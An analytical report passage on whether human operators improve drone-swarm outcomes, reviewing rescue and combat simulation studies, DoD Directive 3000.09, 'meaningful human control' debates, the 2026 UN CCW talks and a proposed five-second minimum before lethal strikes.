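Stop orders, working communication links and expiring authorisations are worth their drawbacks only if the person controlling the swarm makes better decisions than the swarm would alone. A simulation can test this by running the same swarm on the same task with and without a person. The studies closest to this test use rescue missions or games, and each means something different by "without a human".

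### What the person could do

HARIS (Human And Robot Interactive Swarm) is a simulator that runs in a web browser. Hunt, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Demonstrating Performance Benefits of Human-Swarm Teaming*, used it to simulate a search for casualties after a disaster. By default, five drones check 12 places on a map, and an algorithm assigns each drone its destinations. When the swarm works autonomously, a drone has to fly to each place to find out whether somebody is there. When a person takes part, the drone's camera picture appears on the screen during the approach, blurred at first and then sharper. As soon as the person feels sure, they click "Casualty" or "No Casualty", which saves the drone the rest of the journey. The swarm can finish the search without any clicks, but the person's clicks speed it up.

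Popović, Schlafly and colleagues, in *Measuring Human-Robot Team Benefits Under Time Pressure in a Virtual Reality Testbed*, put 16 people inside the scene instead of at a control desk. Wearing headsets, they moved through a simulated city and collected treasures while three adversaries hunted them. Three drones searched from above and marked the people they found on a small map. The drones could not tell the adversaries from three harmless pedestrians, so the player had to work that out. Each participant played ten five-minute rounds, two in each of these conditions:

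| Condition | Who decides where the drones search |
|---|---|
| No drones | Nobody; the player has only a map |
| Waypoint control | The player, who draws a route for each drone |
| User coverage | The player, who shades areas for the drones to divide among themselves |
| Shared coverage | The player and the software together |
| Autonomous coverage | The software |

The baseline was therefore a person playing without a swarm. The useful comparison for human control is between autonomous coverage and the conditions in which the player gave commands, though a person still played the game under autonomous coverage.

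In the three coverage conditions, the software gives every point x on the map a priority φ(x), and the drones plan routes that spend more time where the priority is higher. An earlier version of this method ran on three rovers in DARPA's OFFSET programme. The player's shading produces one set of priorities, φ_u. The software produces another, φ_a, which favours the player's blind spots and the surroundings of people it has already found. Shared coverage adds them together:

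φ_s(x) = w_u φ_u(x) + w_a φ_a(x)

Both weights were 1, so neither side could overrule the other. The software had no information about the treasure's location. Only the player could request drone coverage of the streets ahead.

The cleanest comparison comes from Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue*. Three simulated drones had to map obstacles, search for survivors with an infrared camera and relay messages to a base. A collision, a lost link or a flight into a zone of strong wind ended the mission as a failure. Ten operators each attempted ten randomly generated missions in four ways, which makes 400 trials:

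- They wrote the drones' control program by hand.
- A general language model wrote it from the mission data and the software documentation.
- The researchers' own system wrote it, using a language model with added rescue knowledge and worked examples, and ran its first plan without asking anyone.
- The same system showed its plan to the operator, who could confirm it or reject it with a correction. After a rejection, it planned again.

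The last two conditions differ only in the human check. Ji and colleagues call their design "human-on-the-loop" in their conclusion, but no drone flies until the operator confirms the plan, so the operator is in the loop by this report's definitions.

### What the person added

It is not known whether human-swarm teams score higher than the autonomous swarm in HARIS. Hunt and colleagues expected them to, but did not publish scores or the number of participants. Although the title suggests a result, their paper presents a tool for making the comparison.

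The researchers' score can also favour a faster team that makes more mistakes, because it multiplies the number of classifications per minute by the share that are correct. For example, an autonomous swarm that checks two places a minute and is always right would score 2.0. A team with a hasty person who classifies three a minute and gets 80 per cent right would score 2.4, which is 20 per cent higher even though one in five answers is wrong. The score also gives the same weight to missing a casualty as to sending help to an empty field. If researchers graded the approval of strikes this way, an operator could make up for hitting the wrong vehicles by approving strikes more quickly.

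In the virtual-reality game, the best arrangement seemed to depend on the player's experience with video games. Popović and colleagues divided the participants into eight experts, who had played video games for at least 1,000 hours, and eight novices. Players earned one point for each treasure and three for each life they had left. Novices scored best when the drones were fully autonomous, and experts scored best with shared coverage.

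Neither result is strong. Among novices, the only significant difference was between autonomous drones and waypoint control (p = 0.04). Among experts, the condition had a marginal effect (p = 0.07). Popović and colleagues also report that the conditions affected experts and novices differently, a significant interaction (p = 0.017). But the test statistic they print beside that p-value, 8.82 with four degrees of freedom, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.066. Either the statistic or the reported p-value must be wrong. If it is the p-value, the paper's main conclusion rests on a difference that could fairly easily be due to chance.

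Shared coverage did clearly reduce the number of commands players gave, compared with both conditions in which the drones relied on the player alone. This helps someone who is running away. The experiment is less informative about an operator in a headquarters, who has other distractions but doesn't have to flee.

Of the participants, 93 per cent preferred to direct the drones by shading areas. Only one, a novice, preferred to give no commands. Most novices therefore liked having control, even though novices as a group scored best without it. A commander who asks operators which arrangement they prefer may be misled about which works best.

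The rescue study found a much larger benefit:

| | Program written by hand | General language model | Researchers' system, no feedback | Researchers' system with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful missions | 87% | 11% | 62% | 94% |
| Survivors found | 93.1% | 68.5% | 79.8% | 94.8% |
| Average mission time | 1,295 s | 393 s | 387 s | 463 s |
| Workload as rated by operators (0 to 100) | 71.2 | 68.5 | 42.8 | 28.3 |

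With the human check, the success rate rose by 32 percentage points and the average mission took 76 seconds longer. The check may actually add less time than that, because timing stopped when a mission failed, and missions failed more often without the check.

Better information could have produced more than half of the gain. Without feedback, 38 of the 100 missions failed, 19 of them because a drone collided with a wind zone. These zones appeared at random after the first minute and were not in the model's fixed store of knowledge, but operators could respond to a weather alert, for example by telling the system to avoid the northwest. A weather feed connected to the software might have prevented these failures without any human, which would have raised the success rate to at most 81 per cent and accounted for 19 of the 32 points gained. The other 13 points are better evidence for human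 judgement, since the remaining failures came from poor positions for the relay drone and bad routes around obstacles.

Six of the 100 missions with feedback failed after an operator had confirmed the plan, although Ji and colleagues write that the confirmation step completely removes the risk of errors introduced by the language model during execution. They don't report how often operators rejected a plan that would have worked. The 100 missions in each condition came from only ten people, so they are weaker evidence than missions from 100 different operators would be.

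The paper's workload figures are unreliable. The abstract reports a fall of 42.9 per cent compared with programming by hand, but the scores fell by 42.9 points, from 71.2 to 28.3, which is 60 per cent. More seriously, the text states that feedback raised workload from 28.3 to 42.8, but the results table gives the lower score to the version with feedback. If the text is right, checking plans added noticeably to the work. If the table is right, operators found the task less demanding when they had plans to check, which is possible because the questionnaire also covers frustration and perceived success, and operators would probably be frustrated to see a drone fly into a storm.

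When the operator helped in the rescue study, it was often because they knew something the software did not. Experts in the game might benefit from marking the streets ahead for the same reason. An operator who approves strikes may lack this advantage, because all the pictures and labels come from the swarm. A commander would have it if, for example, they knew that a friendly patrol had changed its route. A human check is therefore likely to help more if the approver has a source of information besides the drones, such as a radio link to troops nearby.

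### The operator in combat models

Agent-based combat models resemble war more closely than rescue games do. But several master's theses from the US Naval Postgraduate School show that such models may represent little of the human operator.

*Employment of Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Drone Swarms* (Gulosh, 2018) bases its model on a mission from the author's own service in Afghanistan, in which a Marine infantry company has to clear a village and seize a weapons cache. In one set of runs, the company has a single hand-launched scouting drone. In the second, it has a swarm that moves as one flock, and in the third, a swarm that splits into two groups to search different areas. The three sets total 32,300 simulated missions, rounded to 30,000 in the abstract.

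The drones carry no weapons. Cheap "seekers" detect people, and drones with better cameras then classify them as friendly, neutral or hostile. A support team on the ground passes enemy positions to a fire support team, which calls in mortars and artillery. Both teams are present with the single drone and with each swarm, so the thesis compares ways of scouting, not swarms with and without a human.

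With either swarm, the company hit on average about twice as many enemies with mortars and artillery as it did with the single drone, but the Marines' average casualties fell only with the divided swarm. Across all the settings tested, the company suffered an average of 25.6 casualties with the divided swarm, about 28 with the single drone and 31.1 with the flock. The thesis's headline figure of up to 50 per cent fewer casualties applies to the best configuration of the divided swarm. The averages are not directly comparable, because Gulosh varied the infantry's walking speed and some of its other abilities only in the runs with the single drone.

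Gulosh did model a human delay, the 30 to 300 seconds the support team took to process a sighting and pass it on. With the flock, this delay had the strongest influence on casualties, and each additional 20 seconds added about one Marine casualty. Runs with a delay below 102 seconds averaged 8.6 fewer casualties than runs with a longer one.

In the model, the delay represents how skilled the team is, and a longer delay never has any benefit because nobody uses the time to look again, doubt a classification or refuse to fire. An extra minute leads to the loss of about three more Marines, whether an officer spends it checking for farmers or looking for the right button. The result is good evidence that delay can be deadly for friendly troops, but it can't show whether the check is worth the delay, because the model leaves out everything the check might prevent.

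Wrongful strikes were possible in the scenario because farmers and their sons had stayed in the village to protect their homes, the fighters dressed like them, and each artillery round killed within 25 metres. Gulosh included civilians to make the drones' search harder but did not track how many died, since the thesis was about how many drones a company needs and which of their features matter. Local people who scouted for the enemy were off limits because harming them would turn the village against the Marines, so Gulosh made them completely invisible to the company and its drones. The simulation therefore left out a decision required in a real village, where somebody would have to see such a person and choose not to shoot.

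Padgett (2017), in *Defensive Swarm*, simulated armed drones that protect a remote base against snipers, mortars and enemy drones. A program called "Command and Control" collects the drones' reports and sends drones with grenades to attack, and nobody approves or vetoes these attacks. The agent called "Operator" is shared code, rather than a simulated person, and gives the other units basic abilities such as finding a route. The swarm stopped 95 per cent of attackers when it had about 5.6 drones per square mile and at least 40 per cent of them were armed.

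When one of Padgett's drones finds a person, it follows that person until the software recognises a sniper, which it has a 65 per cent chance of doing before the sniper fires. Padgett notes that an unknown figure might be someone hiking in the hills. But the thesis's list of agents includes no hikers or other civilians, so every person the drones find on foot is an enemy, and the share of attackers stopped doesn't account for mistaken strikes on civilians. Suppose that four snipers and 60 shepherds were near the base, and that the software mistook only 5 per cent of the shepherds for snipers. On average, it would correctly recognise 2.6 snipers before they fired and wrongly identify three shepherds as snipers. Padgett acknowledges that autonomous drones could attack noncombatants by mistake, and recommends using such a system first in remote places with few civilians.

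*UAV Swarm Tactics* (Gaertner, 2013) simulates a fight between two swarms of 50 drones. There is no central controller, and each drone autonomously follows simple rules. Of the factors Gaertner varied, the weight each swarm gave to attack or defence had the most influence. A commander could set such a weight before launch, so the model gives some idea of how much an early human choice can matter. It does not test whether a person could improve the result by intervening during the fight.

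Changing a rule also had a large effect in Taylor's (2021) *Counter-Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Study*, which simulated a ship defending itself with a laser against as many as 200 drones. Taylor compared different attack formations and different firing orders for the laser. When the laser fired at the nearest drones first, armoured decoys greatly improved the attackers' chances. When it ignored the decoys, the attackers lost much of that advantage. A person might help by choosing which drones to ignore. However, Taylor warns that such engagements can last only a few minutes, so an officer might not spot the decoys in time.

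The models also simplify the drones. In Gulosh's thesis, they launch instantly and the enemy never shoots at them. These simplifications probably make the swarms perform better than they would in combat, with or without a person in charge. Gulosh also warns that the thesis's programs cannot be considered validated.

### Counting successes and wrongful strikes together

The rescue study varied the human role but involved no strikes, and Gulosh's and Padgett's models involved strikes but did not count wrongful ones. To find out whether a person makes an armed swarm safer, and how much this hurts the mission, researchers would have to vary the human role and measure both effects in the same experiment. The four-drone experiment by Cummings and Mitchell did this on a small scale, but every version had an operator. The coastal digital twin had only a scripted supervisor.

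Rescue is an imperfect substitute for such an experiment. In HARIS, a person who can't make out the picture can wait while the drone flies closer, and the worst result is a wasted journey. An operator watching an armed drone approach its target can't wait so freely. Wrongly rejecting a rescue plan loses a minute or so, whereas wrongly rejecting a strike may let a rocket launcher escape, and wrongly approving one may kill a family. People might well adjust their caution to these stakes, so their error rates in rescue missions may not carry over to strikes.

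A study of strikes would also need far more decisions than most experiments with operators provide. Suppose operators let through 10 per cent of wrong targets under one arrangement (p₁) and 5 per cent under another (p₂). For an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of significance, the number of wrong targets needed under each arrangement is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² ≈ 430

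The four-drone experiment had 15 such chances at each level of automation. If one proposal in ten is wrong, operators would have to judge about 4,300 proposals under each arrangement. At 20 seconds per proposal, 12 people working two hours each could judge that many. But the formula assumes that decisions are independent, and one careless participant can make many of the errors, so a real study would need more people.

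Such an experiment is feasible, but it would include unrealistically many wrong proposals. If only one proposal in 100 were wrong, each of the 12 participants would need about 20 hours per arrangement. Adding more wrong targets would shorten this, but participants who keep finding mistakes will probably become more suspicious than an operator whose system is nearly always right.

A cheaper approach would be to put measured human behaviour into a combat model. Instead of Gulosh's single delay, the model could include the time operators take, the share of wrong targets they approve and the share of valid targets they reject. It would also have to count civilian deaths. It might then show a commander, for example, that a 40-second check leads to two more Marine casualties per battle, in line with Gulosh's estimate, but prevents artillery fire on one occupied farmhouse.

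The figures for human operators would be uncertain, so researchers would need to run the model with a wide range of values, as Gulosh did for the drones' sensors. They would also need to measure operators again whenever the software changed, since people may behave differently with new automation.

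## What laws and military policy require of the human

The most general rules come from the law of war, also called international humanitarian law, which applies to every weapon. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, refrain from attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm compared with the military gain, and take feasible precautions. But the law doesn't specify when a person must decide or how many targets one decision may cover.

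Suppose a commander authorizes ten armed drones to attack any rocket launcher they find in a particular valley during the next hour. The drones then search, identify targets and strike without further approval. The authorization may well be lawful if the commander has good reason to think that the valley is empty of civilians and that the software is reliable. Several newer standards, some only proposed, define the human role more precisely, and this authorization would satisfy only some of them.

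### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every strike. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it by hand. In 2018 the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term, whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of warfare and functions of the same weapon.

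The version of 25 January 2023, which replaced one from 2012, still appears to be in force in December 2026. In July, Just Security was arguing that the 2023 definitions needed an update, and the Pentagon must tell Congress about any change within 30 days. The Pentagon is also reorganising its drone forces. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo that gave officials until 4 December to issue guidance for setting up the new command. The deadlines Vincent lists concern organisation, careers, purchasing powers and the choice of a commander, not human judgement.

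The directive classifies weapons by whether an operator or the weapon selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself once someone activates it, and it still counts as autonomous if an operator can override it, for example during a veto window.

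A specific target group is a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and not a type of target, such as one model of tank. If the commander has seen four launchers on video and approves an attack on those four, the drones are being used semi-autonomously, even if their software sets the timing. If the commander instead approves attacks on any launcher in the valley, the software selects the targets, so the ten drones are an autonomous weapon system even though a person set the boundary and the type of target.

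The category also affects whether senior officials have to review the weapon:

| Intended use | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Attack one launcher that the operator has selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Attack four particular launchers that the operator has selected as a group | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Attack any launcher in the valley for an hour | Autonomous | Yes |
| The same, unless an operator vetoes a strike | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Yes |
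| Intercept missiles attacking a staffed base, unless an operator intervenes | Autonomous, operator-supervised | No |

The category in the last row is exempt because it covers local defence against objects, not people, in attacks that leave little time to respond. A similar exemption covers the defence of deployed drones and uncrewed vessels.

Officials review the weapon twice. Before formal development, it needs approval from the Pentagon's policy chief, its research chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, it needs approval again, with the acquisition chief taking the research chief's place. The first review covers the design, including whether it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before the second, developers must test the weapon under realistic conditions and show that they can reprogram it quickly if it does something unintended.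 Lawyers review the weapon at both stages. The directive also requires testers to analyse unanticipated emergent behaviour, which matters especially for swarms.

The senior officials approve a weapon and its intended use. Once they have approved the drones for hunting launchers in open country, a commander can send them out without consulting the Pentagon again. The officials would have to review the drones again if the algorithms, targets or surroundings changed so much that the first approval no longer applied. Approval to attack launchers in open country would probably not cover attacks on soldiers in a town.

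These rules have two gaps. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, although Congress must now be told of any waiver. "Fielding" excludes tests, exercises and experiments, so a trial such as Swarm Forge doesn't need the second approval.

Outsiders can't easily judge how strict the review is. When asked in January 2023 whether any weapon had gone through the review under the 2012 directive, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual systems (Human Rights Watch, 2023). Congress has since required annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of such weapons.

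### Meaningful human control

Many campaigners and some governments want a different standard, "meaningful human control". States have not agreed on a definition. The word "meaningful" is meant to rule out an operator who clicks "approve" without knowing anything about the target. The standard is usually understood to require that the person know how the weapon behaves, have enough time and information to decide, and be able to affect what happens.

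The US standard emphasises judgement, which a commander can exercise entirely before launch, whereas "control" suggests that somebody can still influence the weapon afterwards. For example, a commander who plans carefully and then launches drones without a communications link has exercised judgement but may no longer have control.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants binding rules that preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. So does the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2025), which urged government experts to "reject the automation of killing". At a UN meeting in September 2026, Cuba called for meaningful human judgement and control throughout a weapon's life cycle, and Austria argued that without legal clarity, many national interpretations could undermine international law. Both statements appear in the United Nations' *Seventh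 Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the meeting.

Other states are wary of a new legal duty. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye insists that the words "control and human judgment" add nothing to the existing law of war and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. India warned in September against stigmatising new technologies or impeding legitimate research. Singapore hopes for binding rules but thinks a premature treaty would hardly be effective without the states most capable of building these weapons.

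The disagreement is partly about how strict a standard of meaningful human control would be. If it required a human decision on every target, it would also affect the veto modes of existing air defences such as the Patriot. A looser standard could count limits on area, time and target type as sufficient control, but a government might then describe almost any autonomous weapon as meeting it.

The single approval for ten drones fails the strict version because nobody judges the individual launchers. It might pass the looser one if the valley is empty, the time limit is short and an operator can recall the drones. It would be much harder to defend in a town, or if the drones cut their link, as those near Bakhmut reportedly did. An advance control directive could record how carefully the commander had thought about the mission, but it would not enable anyone to intervene.

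### The UN negotiations

States have discussed these weapons for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of weapons through separate protocols. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

On 4 September 2026, the convention's expert group agreed on elements for a possible instrument. According to the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, they include a requirement for control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law. Italy's delegate said that people could exercise these "directly or indirectly". This appears to allow a single early approval, since a commander who draws a boundary has some indirect influence on each strike.

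The compromise left out much of what is needed to decide such a case. Panama regretted the loss of guidance on applying human judgement and control in practice, and Mexico wanted a clearer definition of both. Brazil complained that the final text no longer mentioned reliability, predictability or traceability, which had appeared in all the earlier drafts. Austria said a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute.

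The major powers described their positions at the meeting in September, and their statements differed more than the consensus suggests:

- **Russia** said that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law of war, but that each state should choose its form. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm.
- **The United States** praised the group for explaining why control and human judgement are necessary for complying with the law. It wanted further work on how existing rules apply, along with voluntary exchanges about national practice.
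- **China** spoke only briefly. It welcomed the report, supported developing rules under the convention and hoped for a mandate acceptable to all. It did not mention human control.

Under Russia's approach, a government could decide for itself that one approval gives enough control over ten drones. The US statement does not rule out the same conclusion, but US forces would still have to follow their own directive.

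Fully autonomous attacks by Ukraine are still the exception, according to the CSIS study. This does not show which rules Ukraine would accept, since a country may refrain from such attacks because the weapons don't yet work well enough.

The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the parties instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an international instrument. They will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law was enough.

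In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), a pro-treaty commentator, describes the last night. At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a text under which they would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States for weakening the text, but the specific objections reported from that night were Russia's.

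The title of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* suggests strong support for a treaty, but Jurist describes the same 98 states as either supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC said it regretted the failure to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

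The UN talks have so far created no new legal duty for the commander in the valley. A future instrument would probably cover the ten drones. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft from last December, describes an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The drones do all three after the commander approves. But the group changed the draft before adopting its report, and even if an instrument covered such a weapon, that alone would not settle whether the weapon was allowed.

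### A five-second minimum

In 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed that at least five seconds should pass between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement. In ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, the policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik argues that Congress should write this minimum into law. An investigator could easily check this delay from a log, but would struggle to prove from it that an operator's judgement had been appropriate or meaningful.

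Viteznik's article begins with a naval officer who receives a recommendation to strike an approaching boat, with a confidence score of 94 per cent. The officer has time to read the score but not to ask whether the intercepted signal comes from the boat in the picture. Viteznik argues that people need time to build situation awareness, because each stage of it depends on the one before, and that haste strengthens automation bias. Because Directive 3000.09 does not specify what counts as judgement, an approval after a quick glance might comply with it.

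The minimum wait would apply by default to lethal decisions about people or platforms, such as ships and vehicles. It would not apply to systems that intercept incoming rockets, shells or missiles. Commanders could waive it when necessary, and the armed forces could require a longer wait in some cases, such as when many civilians were nearby.

An enemy without such a rule would act faster, and Viteznik accepts that the minimum would be a disadvantage if China or Russia fielded weapons that engage at machine speed. But Viteznik argues that US forces already work with delays caused by slow computers and poor communications, that fast systems such as Aegis and Patriot still leave supervisors a few seconds to intervene, and that the most urgent defences would be exempt.

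The first two parts of this reply are weak. A slow link gives the operator no extra time to think, and its delay could come on top of the five seconds. Viteznik puts the Aegis and Patriot windows in the "low single-digit seconds", so some may be shorter than the proposed minimum.

The exemptions are a better answer. A five-second minimum will rarely matter against a parked launcher, and the exemptions would keep it from delaying the interception of a missile. Cases in between are harder, such as an enemy boat about to fire. Commanders could waive the minimum in these cases, but if they did so routinely, it would apply mainly where operators already had plenty of time.

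Little evidence supports five seconds specifically. For the lower limit, Viteznik relies on studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. Drivers with less than about three seconds could not build even minimal situation awareness, and extra time helped up to about seven seconds. Looking up at a road is a different task from deciding whether a vehicle is a lawful target. Even if the comparison holds, the studies support seven seconds at least as well as five.

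To support its upper limit on review time, the article cites research in which delays of about ten seconds in position updates made it significantly harder to identify friend and foe. Those delays made the information outdated, whereas an operator who watches live video for ten seconds has a current picture throughout. The finding supports keeping the picture up to date, but it doesn't show that ten seconds of review would be too long.

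Viteznik also mentions the Tornado accident in Iraq, in which the Patriot operator had less than ten seconds, and concedes that five seconds might not have prevented it. If anything, the accident suggests that five seconds can be too short. In the nine-country experiment, some people followed random advice even with seven or ten seconds. The evidence therefore supports giving operators more than about three seconds, but the choice of five is a political compromise between review and speed.

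The proposal also does not guarantee five seconds of attention. An operator could approve a strike after one second, and the machine could wait out the other four. If the operator was busy with another request, all five seconds could pass before anyone looked at the target. One advantage is that the operator could move on while the machine waited, so a queue of requests would not necessarily grow.

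How the five-second wait applies to the ten drones depends on what counts as the machine's recommendation. If it is the mission plan that the commander approved at two o'clock, the wait ends long before any drone finds a launcher. If each drone makes a new recommendation when it finds a launcher, it must wait five seconds before striking, but the single approval doesn't require anyone to look at the target during that time. Viteznik wants people to understand a machine's actions before they happen, which favours reviewing each target separately. Even then, if all ten drones found launchers at the same moment and their waits ran simultaneously, one operator would have half a second for each target.
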